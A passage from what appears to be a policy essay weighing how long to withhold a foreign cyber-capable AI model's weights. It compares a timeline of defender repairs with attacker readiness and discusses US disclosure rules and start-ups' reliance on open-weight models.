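The standards disagree about how long to restrict the cyber model. If defenders get access on the day of the announcement, they finish their repairs on day 90. If the weights are released on day 30, attackers are ready on day 50, and the networks are exposed for 40 days. Holding the weights until day 70 prevents this exposure, because attackers are then not ready until day 90. The speech-derived standard doesn't support a restriction beyond day 70, since the repairs will be finished by the time attackers are ready.

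Under the tiers, the restriction might never end, because the model can still attack any unrepaired network. If the repairs counted as evidence that the risk was under control, the tiers would give much the same result as the speech-derived standard. Seger and colleagues would probably be slower to release the model because they expected attackers to gain more than defenders. The industry letter on Microsoft's website (2026) argues instead that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Both could be right at different times, since attackers may gain more on day 50 and defenders more after day 90.

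A delay might not be necessary. If the closed models were four months ahead, defenders with access to them could have found most of the same flaws and finished a 90-day repair programme before the announcement. That depends on whether the closed laboratories allow this work and whether the closed and open models find the same flaws.

The company abroad can ignore all these verdicts, and a lasting American ban would mostly hurt the people who obeyed it. AI Central's *Cui Bono* describes a July 2026 letter, sent to the White House on behalf of 179 start-ups, that presented access to foreign open-weight models as necessary for commercial survival.

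As of November 2026, the American government had not restricted Chinese AI companies. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials were considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The rule might discourage an airline or a bank from using these models, but it would not discourage a criminal. Officials' most useful response to the cyber model would be to start repairs on the day of the announcement, with the foreign company's help if it agrees and with the best closed models if not.
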